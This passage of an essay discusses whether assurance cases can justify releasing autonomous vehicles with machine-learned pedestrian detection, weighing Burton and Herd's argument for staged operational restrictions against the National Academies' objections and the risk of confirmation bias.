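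*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a way to update confidence in a safety argument while the system is operating. Subjective logic represents uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief, so it can distinguish a claim with strong evidence on both sides from one with hardly any evidence. The method could help developers notice when a claim has lost support. However, Burton and Herd caution that numerical confidence methods depend on input values that are uncertain and partly subjective.

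### Can an assurance case justify release?

Burton and Herd carefully defend assurance cases. They accept that uncertainty will remain, and propose that developers restrict the environment, task and system until the argument is strong enough, then lift the restrictions gradually as evidence from operation accumulates. Developers would not have to prove before the first journey that there are no unknown causes of failure.

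A restriction such as a speed limit can reduce the harm from a detection failure even when the cause is unknown. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 5 m/s², a shuttle travelling at 15 km/h stops within about 6 metres. If an unfamiliar coat delays detection until the pedestrian is 10 metres away, the shuttle can still stop in time. At 50 km/h, the same delay would lead to a collision. The lower speed does not help if the detector never recognises the person, so the shuttle would also need a sensor that responds to any obstacle.

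The National Academies make the strongest case against relying on evidence gathered before release. They find that the validity of machine-learned components depends on assumptions that developers cannot check before deployment, particularly assumptions about detecting unfamiliar inputs. They also find that current components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events. In their view, developers must redesign the components to maintain verified accuracy throughout the operating domain.

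The National Academies describe UL 4600 as a good example of a tool for developing safety cases, so they don't reject the method. They question how much a safety case can establish with today's networks. No safety-critical product comes with proof against every unknown cause of failure, but engineers usually know much more about how a brake can fail than about how a network can miss a pedestrian. This objection therefore holds for unrestricted city traffic, and Burton and Herd's own criterion leads to much the same result.

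Another objection is that the people who write the case may be prone to confirmation bias. Even an honest team that has to argue that its car is safe may look for supporting evidence and interpret doubtful results favourably. With a release date approaching, the team may accept the 98 per cent score for partly hidden pedestrians without asking how many of them had hidden legs. A well-drawn diagram of claims can make this omission harder to notice, because every box has some evidence attached to it.

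Defenders can reply that a written argument exposes these choices to criticism. Testers who search for counterexamples to the safety contract, for instance, have an incentive to find failures. The National Academies recommend a separate team for verification and validation, with its own data requirements. They also suggest that several teams write requirements independently, and treat good agreement between them as an important sign of validity. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* mentions attempts to have language models generate "defeaters", or reasons an argument might fail.

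Each remedy is limited by the critics' knowledge and independence. Teams with the same background may overlook the same problems, and a language model may raise objections as conventional as the original argument. Critics also need the authority to delay a release. Still, dropping the assurance case would not remove the bias, because the company would have to make the same judgement without writing down its reasons. Unless the case states which pedestrians the 98 per cent figure covers, a reviewer cannot ask about those whose legs are hidden.
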